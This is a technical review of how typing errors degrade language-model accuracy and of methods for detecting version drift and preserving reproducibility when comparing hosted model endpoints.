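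Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, found the opposite for Qwen3-8B. On 164 GSM8K problems, the loss from neighbouring-key errors was 6.8 points without reasoning and 1.8 points with it. Their tests left numbers, answer options and formatting instructions intact, while Zhu and colleagues don't mention protecting these. A reasoning model can work out a misspelled word from its context, but it usually can't recover a changed number. That could explain why the two studies disagree on arithmetic, but not the large loss on HellaSwag.

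### From a wrong letter to a wrong answer

Zhu and colleagues propose that the damage happens in three steps.

1. **The word breaks up.** A common word is often a single token. A misspelled version usually isn't in the model's vocabulary, so the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits it into rarer pieces.
2. **The content changes.** The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the lists for the pieces differ from the list for the intended word.
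3. **Attention shifts.** At each layer, the model computes how much weight each token should give to the tokens before it. These weights are called attention, and the fragments often draw more than their share. In one GSM8K problem, errors lengthened the prompt from 48 to 63 tokens, the fragments took 67 percent of the attention in the layers examined, and Llama's answer changed from 14 to 4.

Models can reverse some of this damage. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, identified neurons that are especially active when a word has a typo. Those in the early and late layers use nearby text to correct the typo, and those in the middle layers use the wider context.

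Chan and colleagues studied a different kind of damage in GPT-2, replacing the original tokens with random ones. They then restored the clean-text output of each of the model's 144 attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention, one at a time. Restoring heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to recovered more of the model's performance. The correlation between copying and recovery was 0.73 after accounting for layer and head strength, but this doesn't show that copying spreads the damage.

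To separate the effects of content and attention, Zhu and colleagues ran four models on GSM8K problems with swapped letters and restored the content, the attention or both from the clean version. The table shows the percentage of lost accuracy that each repair recovered. Negative figures mean that accuracy fell further.

| Restored | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
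| Attention only | −41 | −25 | −59 | −164 |
| Content only | +56 | +25 | −27 | +21 |
| Both | +71 | +54 | +45 | −50 |

With 100 problems per model, many of these figures are imprecise. Qwen's are the least reliable because it had lost only 14 points to begin with. Restoring both is close to giving the model the clean text, so the recovery in three models is expected. Restoring clean attention alone did harm, significantly in three of the four models. This result is more informative because it shows that attending to the right place doesn't help a model if the content there is wrong.

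Reducing attention to unusual tokens also backfired, lowering Llama's GSM8K accuracy by up to 31 points. The model evidently needs these fragments to identify the misspelled word. The amount of diverted attention also does not predict how much accuracy falls across tasks, since Llama's accuracy fell further on GSM8K than on BoolQ even though its attention shifted less.

### Is the splitting to blame?

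Misspelled prompts are longer as well as more fragmented, so Zhu and colleagues compared them with correctly spelled prompts padded to the same length, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 GSM8K problems. Accuracy was 69.4 percent on the originals, 68.6 with fillers, 66.2 with neutral padding and 64.2 with neighbouring-key errors. The ten-problem difference between the last two could easily be chance. Swapped letters split the words as much as neighbouring-key errors did, yet the model scored 68.2 percent, higher than with neutral padding.

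Because of that exception, Zhu and colleagues rely more on an analysis of 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean version correctly. A one-standard-deviation increase in splitting nearly doubled the odds of a wrong answer. But the analysis pools prompts with errors in 5 to 30 percent of their words, so the prompts with more splitting also had more errors of every kind.

The experiments also differ in how much misspellings reduced performance. All the losses below are for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with a tenth of the words changed.

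| Experiment | Problems | Loss from neighbouring keys (points) | Loss from swapped letters (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 18.0 | 27.8 |
| Length control | 500 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Text repair | 100 | 16 | 14 |
| Replacing damaged token content | 100 | 38 | not tested |
| Restoring attention and content | 100 | not tested | 34 |

Small samples could explain some of this, but not the gap between 27.8 and 1.2 points in the two largest tests. Those tests must have differed in the problems, the prompt or the way the errors were made. The length control is therefore weak evidence about the cause of the large loss in the main test.

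Retokenization isolates the effect of splitting more cleanly, because it cuts the same correctly spelled text into different tokens. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), splitting MMLU exam questions into single characters lowered accuracy by 7.3 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 24.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and 29.1 for OLMo 2 7B. But for Llama, breaking up every word reduced performance less than swapping letters in a tenth of the words did in the main test by Zhu and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that splitting doesn't fully explain the harm from misspellings.

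Models partly learn to tolerate unusual splits during training. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo 2 7B through its training. In all but the final layer, its internal states for re-split text moved closer to those for the same text split normally. On programming problems, its failures with unusual splits fell along with its ordinary failures, and both dropped sharply when training on example answers began. The finished model solved more problems with typos in the prompt than with correctly spelled but re-split text, although re-splitting also lengthened the prompt more than the typos did.

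Hu and colleagues found that the share of original tokens that survived a change correlated strongly with its effect on accuracy. Across 18 kinds of change, the correlation was 0.79, compared with only −0.28 for the share of new tokens. Several errors in one word were especially harmful. Putting three errors in each of 20 percent of the words did about twice as much damage as putting one error in each of 50 percent, probably because a word with one wrong letter is still recognisable.

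### When the error changes a number

Swapping digits in a math problem, such as turning 12 into 21, usually changes the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues examined 237 GSM8K cases that models had answered correctly before letters and digits were swapped. The answer became wrong in 77 percent of the cases where a swap affected a number and in 33 percent of the others. Once they accounted for whether a swap affected a number, neither the share of damaged tokens nor the diverted attention predicted failure.

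They interpret this as the loss of evidence that the model can't find elsewhere in the prompt. That's true, but if a typo changes 12 to 21, an answer that is right for the altered problem isn't a failure of robustness. The typo also need not split the number into several tokens, since 12 and 21 can each be a single token.

The published rates don't show how often a number was changed. If it was 30 percent of the time, the overall failure rate would be 0.3 × 77 + 0.7 × 33, or about 46 percent, and half of those failures would be in problems with a changed number. Not all of these failures would be invalid, because a model could also misread the words in the same problem. Some of the failures without a changed number may be run-to-run variation. When Hu and colleagues scored the same clean questions twice, 7.5 percent of the answers switched between right and wrong.

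Other comparisons suggest that changed numbers had a large effect. On BoolQ, PIQA and HellaSwag, the four open models lost about as much on average from swapped letters as from neighbouring keys, with differences within about 2 points. On GSM8K, they lost 24 points from swaps and 13 from neighbouring keys. Hu and colleagues protected the numbers and found the reverse on GSM8K, with losses of 1.9 points from swaps and 4.2 from neighbouring keys. Their models and settings were different, but when they varied the number of errors, accuracy stayed flat until about 12 percent of the words had one.

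Zhu and colleagues also ran a test on GSM-IC, whose problems contain an added irrelevant sentence. Swaps in the relevant text lowered scores by 21.0 points, while swaps in the irrelevant sentence lowered them by 2.5. This confirms that the location of an error matters, but the relevant text includes the numbers that determine the answer.

Much of the GSM8K loss from swapped letters is therefore probably not a valid robustness failure. A tester could find out how much by working out the correct answer to each altered problem and counting how often the model gives it. Changed numbers can't explain most of the losses on PIQA and HellaSwag, which contain few numbers. Those losses are still surprisingly steep. With errors in 30 percent of the words, Gemma 2's accuracy on PIQA fell from 84.3 to about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. Testers should check that the errors haven't damaged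 the option labels or the instructions before they attribute such losses to the model's difficulty with misspelled text.

### Repairing the text

The obvious defence is to correct the input before the model answers. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in percent with each of three repairs, on 100 examples per task. The repaired scores are calculated from the share of lost accuracy that Zhu and colleagues report each method recovers.

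| Input | BoolQ, neighbouring keys | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, neighbouring keys | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 83 | 83 | 81 | 81 |
| Errors left in | 73 | 73 | 65 | 67 |
| Spell-checker | 76 | 72 | 67 | 63 |
| Warning about errors in the prompt | 58 | 65 | 61 | 60 |
| Model corrects the text first | 13 | 11 | 73 | 67 |

The spell-checker made little difference, and the warning made every result worse. When the model corrected the text itself, it recovered half of the loss that neighbouring-key errors caused on GSM8K, but its BoolQ score fell from 73 to 13 percent. Zhu and colleagues attribute this drop to changes to the passage, but 13 percent is far below what guessing would score, so most of the replies probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read.

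A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did better as the corrector in one of the four conditions, raising BoolQ accuracy with neighbouring-key errors from 72 to 80 percent, about the same as on clean text. In the other three conditions it recovered none of the lost accuracy, which was 8 points on BoolQ with swapped letters and about 20 on GSM8K. Changed numbers may partly explain the GSM8K results, since a corrector cannot detect that 21 used to be 12.

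Wrong corrections and numbers that can't be recovered explain failed repairs more simply than Zhu and colleagues' argument that each repair restores either content or attention but not both. Their argument doesn't fit spelling correction, since a correctly restored word gives the model the original tokens and so restores both. Their automatic repair, which looked for rare, improbable or heavily split words, recovered the original word only 67 to 70 percent of the time and wrongly changed 22 to 25 percent of words. It didn't significantly raise accuracy in any of eight combinations of model and task.

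Restoring the exact clean tokens returned all four models to their original accuracy. This is an upper bound rather than a usable method, because it requires the text the user meant to type.

Rewriting input can lower accuracy more than the errors it removes. Hu and colleagues turned GSM8K questions into imitation transcripts of casual speech. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points when models were given these transcripts, and by 26.3 points when a language model first condensed them into short written questions. Across all their benchmarks, a model used to check the condensed versions classified only 73 percent as still asking the same question. A lighter clean-up that kept the facts in order lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, which was no better than leaving the transcripts alone.

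### Changing the model

Zhou and colleagues, in their work on non-adversarial robustness, found that random changes to a prompt often push a model's internal values in a consistent direction. If typos tend to lower the score for "yes", for instance, adding the average loss back should correct some of the errors. They call this debiasing. For an output score $M_i(x)$, the corrected score is

$$M_i^*(x) = M_i(x) - b_i(x)$$

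where $b_i(x)$ is the predicted shift. They estimate it by linear regression from pairs of clean and altered prompts, so they don't need the correct answers, but they do need access to the model's weights. The table shows average results on classification tasks chosen because the changes had lowered accuracy. The losses and the effect on clean prompts are percentages of the accuracy on clean prompts.

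| Model and change | Loss before correction (%) | Share of loss recovered (%) | Effect on clean prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layout | 26.2 | 20.1 | −4.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B, layout | 16.7 | 67.8 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, layout | 17.9 | 93.4 | −2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, text | 21.3 | 66.4 | −16.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, text | 26.9 | 51.1 | −12.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, text | 2.8 | 55.2 | −1.1 |

One task lowers Llama's average recovery for layout changes. On that task, the changes had reduced performance by only 3 percent, and the correction reduced it further. Recovery on the other five tasks averaged 58 percent.

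Debiasing would raise overall accuracy only if enough prompts contained such changes. Judging by the results for each task, that means more than about 55 percent of prompts for Llama with altered text, and about 15 percent for Qwen with layout changes. In a preliminary trial on free-text answers, correcting one of Qwen's early layers recovered 63 to 123 percent of the loss, depending on the task, but correcting a late layer made results worse on every task.

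Another approach is to train the model on varied prompts. Consistency training penalises a model for responding differently to inputs that mean the same thing. One such method, called PPCL, minimises

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{original}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{reworded}} + \lambda_3\,\text{JSD}$$

The first two terms measure the model's error on each wording, compared with the correct answer. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the model's output probabilities differ between the two wordings, and the λs set the weight of each term.

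*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared PPCL with training on several wordings of each instruction. It tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on tasks that weren't in the training data. For Llama 3.2 1B, training on several wordings, with one wording per batch, raised the ROUGE-L score on the worst wording from 0.210 to 0.363. PPCL usually did no better. It made some models' outputs more consistent on the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. With every method, the gap between the best and worst wording was still 40 to 57 percent of performance. The tests reworded the instructions but didn't add typing errors.

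Some forms of consistency training use no correct answers, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes in its definition. A model trained this way could satisfy the objective by giving the same wrong answer to every version of an input.

Hu and colleagues kept only the clean questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, then trained it to give the same answers to casual-speech versions of them. Strong training raised accuracy on casual speech from 57.2 to 58.3 percent but lowered accuracy on clean questions from 60.9 to 58.0 percent. Gentler training largely preserved accuracy on clean questions but didn't improve it on casual speech.

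Adversarial training includes inputs designed to make the model fail. According to Zhou and colleagues, it needs correct answers to train on and a great deal of computing power. *AnchorPrompt* (2026) describes a related method that needs less computing power, for models that take audio as well as text. It trains only a soft prompt, a short sequence of number lists that goes into the model alongside the ordinary input. Training on clean and altered inputs improved accuracy against hostile inserted text and audio in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy on clean inputs rose in six combinations and fell by 0.1 to 1.2 points in the other three. The gains against ordinary noise were less consistent, and one model that already handled noise well barely changed.

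## Comparing models whose versions and interfaces change

Testing whether a repair works requires comparing scores measured before and after it, often weeks apart. If the model runs behind a commercial API, the provider may have changed it in the meantime. An endpoint is the address and model name through which a provider serves a model. Drift is a change over time in what an endpoint returns for the same input. Comparisons between models are also difficult because two results published under the same model name may come from different systems.

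### What a model name covers

OpenAI offered GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT as Instant, Thinking and Pro. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, it withdrew all three from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 but kept them in the API. A paper that says only "we tested GPT-5.1" could mean any of them, with or without ChatGPT's own instructions and tools. "GPT-6.2" is also too vague, since it could mean GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. Both have the same release date, 17 November 2026, in endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, but Astra did better on *Humanity's First Exam*.

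When a model's weights are public, several companies may serve it under the same name but with different hardware and quantization. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) treats the model name in a hosted API as a claim, because the client normally sees only the reply and any details the provider returns with it.

A result therefore needs at least these details:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Snapshot (a dated version that the provider offers as fixed) | A provider can point an undated name at a new version |
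| Provider | Two companies may run the same weights differently |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) | It can change every answer while the weights stay the same |
| Reasoning effort | Some models answer much more consistently at high effort |
| Sampling settings and output limit | A reasoning model can use up its tokens before it answers |
| Quantization | Less precise weights can change the output |
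| Tools | A model that can run code may avoid arithmetic errors |
| Scoring code | A program that misreads replies can make a model look unreliable |
| Date and time of each request | Without them, nobody can match a change in the results to a change at the provider |

Researchers often don't report the exact model they used or its settings. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, examined 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Eight identified the model only as "LLM" or "ChatGPT", and only 29 reported the temperature.

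### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known evidence of a model getting worse comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, and the share of its programs that were "directly executable" fell from 52 to 10 percent.

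The study compared two dated snapshots, so it measured a difference between versions. A developer who kept using the March snapshot would not have been affected, but one who used an undated model name would have got the new behaviour once OpenAI moved that name to the new version.

The first release of the paper had reported a much larger fall in accuracy on primes, from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, using 500 numbers that were all prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply by Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost ability. A model acquires its abilities in pre-training, which is expensive and happens once. Fine-tuning happens regularly and affects which of them the model uses for a given prompt.

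Narayanan and Kapoor gave four models 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always called them prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. They concluded that all four models were equally bad at identifying primes and were guessing, some mostly "prime" and others mostly "composite".

The later figures support them about the June version. If it still got 2.4 percent of the primes right, an overall score of 51.1 percent on equal numbers of primes and composites means it got 99.8 percent of the composites right, so it was answering "composite" almost every time.

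The March version was probably better than Narayanan and Kapoor concluded. If it still got 97.6 percent of the primes right, its overall score of 84.0 percent implies that it got about 70 percent of the composites right, which a model that always says "prime" could not do. The results may differ because the composites did. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30 so that the models couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. About 95 percent of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have such a factor, so an ordinary sample is much easier.

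The prompt, which asked the model to think step by step, explains much of the rest. In the all-prime test, the March version wrote 821 characters on average, while the June version did not follow the request and wrote about four. Chen and colleagues also asked the models to count happy numbers, which reach 1 when you repeatedly replace the number with the sum of its squared digits, both with and without the request for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

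| Version | Without the request | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 27.0 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4, June | 32.0 | 35.2 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 32.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 27.6 | 48.2 |

GPT-4 did slightly better in June than in March without the request, but its accuracy with the request fell by 48 points. This looks like a change in how the model responded to an instruction, although the figures don't show whether another prompt would have made the June version reason as well as the March one.

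The fall in code quality came from formatting. The June version wrapped its programs in the marks that make code display neatly in a chat window, and the testing site rejected them. After Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, GPT-4 solved 52 percent of the problems in March and 70 percent in June. With only 50 problems, the improvement could be partly luck, but there was no sign of a decline. Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the extra text but wrong to say that the study checked only whether the code formed a valid program, since the site also tested the code.

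Format also accounts for a large apparent improvement. GPT-4, using a program that lets it look up facts in Wikipedia, scored 1.2 percent in March and 37.8 percent in June. In one example, the March version found the right answer, but the program couldn't read it because the reply broke the required format.

So the reply was mostly right about the model's ability, but a product whose software expected plain code would still have stopped working. A robustness tester who had kept the March scores and scoring program would have mistaken the new formatting for a weakness in the model's code.

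Total scores can also hide changes. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical exam fell from 86.6 to 82.4 percent between versions, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed. For opinion questions, Chen and colleagues controlled for run-to-run variation by rerunning each version. GPT-3.5 changed 27 percent of its answers between the March and June versions, while reruns of the same version disagreed on 2.8 percent for March and 7.0 percent for June. Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates leaves about 22 points, so run-to-run variation explains little of the change.

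### Changes under an unchanged name

Some models change without a new version number. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. The provider could point that name at updated versions, so testers can't tell from the name alone which version answered.

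A model's answers can change even when its weights don't. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on X received answers shaped by an altered system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. A test of Grok through X during one of these incidents would have measured the effect of the altered prompt along with the model.

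Outsiders can look for such changes in three main ways. The simplest is to rerun a benchmark, which shows whether the model got better or worse at something. But frequent reruns soon become expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A benchmark also scores each answer only as right or wrong, so it can miss a change in tone or format, and detecting a small change in accuracy takes hundreds of questions.

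### Comparing the outputs themselves

The second approach needs no correct answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024; not the Gao who led the hiring audit) describes a test of whether the same model could have produced two collections of outputs, one from a trusted source, such as the published weights, and the other from the endpoint. To check for drift, a tester can use the endpoint's own earlier outputs in place of the trusted source.

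In their main test, the model continues 25 short passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each. For every pair of continuations, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates the average for pairs within the reference collection ($\bar{k}_{RR}$), for pairs within the endpoint's collection ($\bar{k}_{EE}$), and for mixed pairs ($\bar{k}_{RE}$). The distance between the collections, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

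$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{RR} + \bar{k}_{EE} - 2\,\bar{k}_{RE}$$

If reference pairs match in 9 positions on average, endpoint pairs in 11 and mixed pairs in 8, the distance is 9 + 11 − 2 × 8 = 4 (before any scaling). On average, the outputs resemble others from their own collection more than those from the other collection. The calculation allows for run-to-run variation in the same way as the correction for perturbation tests. If *k* is 1 for identical outputs and 0 for all others, the MMD is exactly twice that correction.

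When the researchers quantized or watermarked open models, the test detected the change at a median rate of 77.4 percent. It detected every replacement of one model with another, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three in four. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, with each audit costing less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints returned outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

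Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a different distribution isn't always worse. On programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39 percent of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. The researchers disclose that one of them co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, and say that no provider learned of the results before publication.

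The method can miss changes. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), it detected quantization of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time, and often close to 5 percent, its false alarm rate. The paper also found large distances between instances of the same model at a reputable provider. A failed test therefore shows that two systems behave differently, but the tester still has to find out why.

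### Tracking the probabilities of one token

The third approach uses the model's next-token probabilities. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. A small change to the model can shift these numbers long before it changes the chosen word. Chauvin and colleagues use them in a method called log-probability tracking:

1. **Send a tiny prompt.** The prompt is the letter "x", and the API returns one token with the log-probabilities of the likeliest candidates.
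2. **Repeat it.** The numbers fluctuate between identical requests, so the tester collects perhaps ten replies in each of two periods.
3. **Fill the gaps.** If a candidate is missing from one reply, the program gives it the lowest log-probability in that reply.
4. **Average each token's values.** With *n* tokens, and averages $\bar{a}_i$ in the first period and $\bar{b}_i$ in the second, the test statistic is

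$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i\right|$$

5. **Shuffle the replies.** The program pools all 20, splits them at random into two groups of ten and calculates *S* again, many times over.

Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.40, −1.60 and −3.00 in the first week and −0.55, −1.30 and −3.15 in the second. The averages differ by 0.15, 0.30 and 0.15, so *S* is 0.20. If nothing had changed, it wouldn't matter which week a reply came from, and random splits of the replies would often give a value that large. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.20, the *p*-value is 0.004 and the model, or something around it, has probably changed.

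The shuffling in step 5 is a permutation test, and Model Equality Testing can use one too. A permutation test allows the fluctuations to follow any distribution, but it assumes that the replies are interchangeable when nothing has changed. If an endpoint uses one kind of server by day and another by night, comparing day with night will produce an alarm even though the provider updated nothing.

Chauvin and colleagues compared the three approaches on 290 altered copies of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The changes ranged from one step of extra training to the removal of most of the weights. The AUC in the table is the chance that a changed model gets a higher difference score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5.

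| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Tracking is clearly cheaper, but its lead over the algebra questions in accuracy is less certain because the intervals overlap. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one sample per prompt each hour. At that rate, collecting the 20 replies for one test takes 20 hours. Requesting all 20 every hour would still cost only about $2.80 a year.

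They also monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Nobody has confirmed these changes. Two providers didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. At least one suspected change was probably superficial, because the displayed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

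None of the 37 was at OpenAI, where they monitored 19 endpoints. Angermeir and colleagues quote OpenAI as promising not to make changes to a fixed snapshot that affect its outputs. The result is some evidence that OpenAI keeps this promise, but only for fairly large changes, because the monitoring ignored any shift less than 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level to avoid false alarms.

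The method needs log-probabilities, which most endpoints don't return. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23 percent) returned them. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 on that gateway, which raises the method's cost. Checking a single token can't detect a change that affects only later text, such as a new length limit. A shift in the log-probabilities doesn't show whether the answers got worse, so the tester should rerun a benchmark after an alarm.

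### Behavioural fingerprints

Where log-probabilities aren't available, a tester can compare the meaning of many short replies. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send 800 short requests, turn each reply into an embedding and store the results as a fingerprint. Every few hours, their system makes a new fingerprint and measures its distance from the first. It adds up the evidence over time, so repeated small differences eventually trigger an alarm, but frequent checks don't cause many false alarms.

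In controlled trials, the system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and different quantization at the first fingerprint after each change. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The paper lists one example of each kind of change, so these trials don't establish how often the system would miss a change.

Checking every four hours would take about 1.75 million requests a year, compared with 8,760 for tracking one token hourly, but it works on any endpoint that returns text.

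The system also monitored several providers serving the same open model, Kimi K2, in November 2025. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no changes. At DeepInfra, nearly every new fingerprint raised an alarm. This suggests constant variation, perhaps from requests going to different machines, more than a series of separate updates. In December 2025, the provider Parasail confirmed the cause of one alarm, saying that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The weights may have been the same throughout, but someone whose perturbation test spanned the switch could have mistaken its effects for a loss of robustness.

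### Whether a score carries over to the next release

Buyers sometimes treat a score for one version as a guide to the next. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested this assumption on three successive generations of four open model lines: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They used 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next. They estimated that random variation alone would have produced a change of about 2.2 points. Of the 40 changes, 19 were for the worse.

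Qwen's truthfulness score fell the most, from 51.3 to 24.7 percent between two models of the same size. The scoring could explain part of this drop. One of the three prompts asked the models to elaborate before answering, and the scoring program counted the last option letter in the response as the answer, but the models could write only 64 tokens. A model that wrote a longer explanation could hit that limit before giving its answer. Fan and colleagues didn't keep the individual answers, so nobody can check whether this happened.

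The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and four of the five tests were modified versions of the originals, so the 8-point figure is a poor estimate for a large commercial model. It is still a good reason to retest each release. Whether the changes came from the models or from how they format their answers, they would make a comparison unreliable.

### When the old model is gone

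Researchers can retest a model only while it still runs. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) collected 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. For 42 percent of these mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper appeared or planned to retire it within two years. The table shows four of the models.

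| Model | Retirement date | Papers | Papers published after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23 October 2026 | 2,466 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 October 2025 | 172 | 57 |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | 170 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 September 2025 | 101 | 43 |

The zeros reflect the study's timing, as it covered papers up to March 2026. Wolfrath and colleagues also left out abstracts with no model name more specific than "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and the results in those abstracts are even harder to repeat.

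Researchers can fully repeat an old comparison only while every model in it is still available. *METAL* tested three models in 2023, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Anyone can still run Llama 2, but OpenAI has scheduled the remaining GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots for shutdown.

Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat published results. Of the 85 papers they examined, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those appeared to come with complete code and data. Only five of the 18 could be run. Two of these reproduced in part, and three did not reproduce.

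The largest gap was in a study of translating programs between languages. The original paper reported that 79.9 percent of GPT-4's translations from Python worked, but in 15 repetitions the average was never above 56 percent. Drift may not explain the whole gap. Some of it could come from using a different snapshot, since the original paper didn't say which one it used, or from the environment for running the translated programs, which Angermeir and colleagues had to build because the paper didn't supply a ready-made one.

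Most failures had ordinary causes, such as missing scripts and unspecified software versions. Retired models affected five of the 18 papers. Model retirement was the only obstacle specific to commercial models, and the only one that more careful authors couldn't have avoided.

The same problem now affects the reproduction study, which used the snapshots gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for both.

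Hosted open models can disappear even faster. Sarkar (2026) ranked eight of them in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* by how consistently they described the structure of a prompt. The provider withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Anyone with the hardware can still download open weights and run them, but the outputs may differ from those of the provider's version. Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, so could still check the old results and correct several mistakes in the analysis.

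One of those mistakes concerned models that had seemed unavailable. Sarkar's program stopped waiting for a response after 60 seconds, and slow reasoning models may have needed longer. In a later check of 11 models, eight failed to return a usable answer when limited to 1,500 tokens, but all eight returned one when the limit was 8,000.

### Running a comparison

Testers can't stop a provider from changing a model, but they can design their tests so that a change affects the results less and leaves evidence that it happened.

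1. **Run all the models in the same period, with the requests mixed.** For each question, send the original and changed versions to every model in random order. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that some providers may use lighter models at busy times. If one model runs in the morning and another in the evening, the time of day could look like a difference between them.

2. **Include an open-weight model on your own machine.** Keep its weights, software and settings fixed. If its score changes between two rounds, the cause is probably in the test, such as an edited scoring program. If it stays the same while a commercial model's score moves, drift becomes the likelier explanation.

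3. **Store every raw output.** Besides the inputs and outputs, save the time and all the settings, and keep errors and refusals too. A later scoring program can then read the old replies, which wouldn't be possible if only the percentages had survived.

4. **Rerun a fixed set of questions.** Send the same 100 or so at the start, in the middle and at the end, with several runs each. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends checking results by category of risk, because an overall average can hide a decline in one of them.

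5. **Test the replacement before the old model goes.** OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" between the announcement of its retirement and its shutdown. During that time, a tester can run the old and new models side by side on the same questions.

The rerun should include both original and changed inputs. Suppose a team measured 90 percent accuracy on clean questions in March and 80 percent on mistyped ones in September. The 10-point difference could come from the typing errors, from drift or from both. To separate them, the team needs all four of these results:

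| | Clean questions | Mistyped questions | Loss from typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| September | 84% | 80% | 4 points |
| Change since March | −6 points | −5 points | −1 point |

Typing errors lowered accuracy by 4 points in September, and the other 6 points of the apparent loss come from drift on clean questions. The bottom right figure measures the change in robustness itself. The loss from typing errors shrank by one point, which is very weak evidence that robustness changed. With 500 questions, and typing errors switching about 10 percent of answers between right and wrong, the 95 percent interval for this change would be roughly 4 points either way if the two losses vary independently.

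If a provider retires a model version before a team has tested it on altered questions, such as mistyped ones, the team's comparison will always lack those results. Stored outputs can't supply them, because the team never sent the altered questions to that version. Teams should therefore run the altered questions in the first round, even if they are interested only in accuracy on the unchanged questions at the time.

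### Whether to require drift records

*ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 position paper, proposes that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) require three things from any paper whose main claims depend on a hosted API: a small set of probes, a script for rerunning them, and a machine-readable record of what the authors tested. The probes would check properties that should stay the same, such as whether the model follows a required format, calls tools correctly or refuses certain requests.

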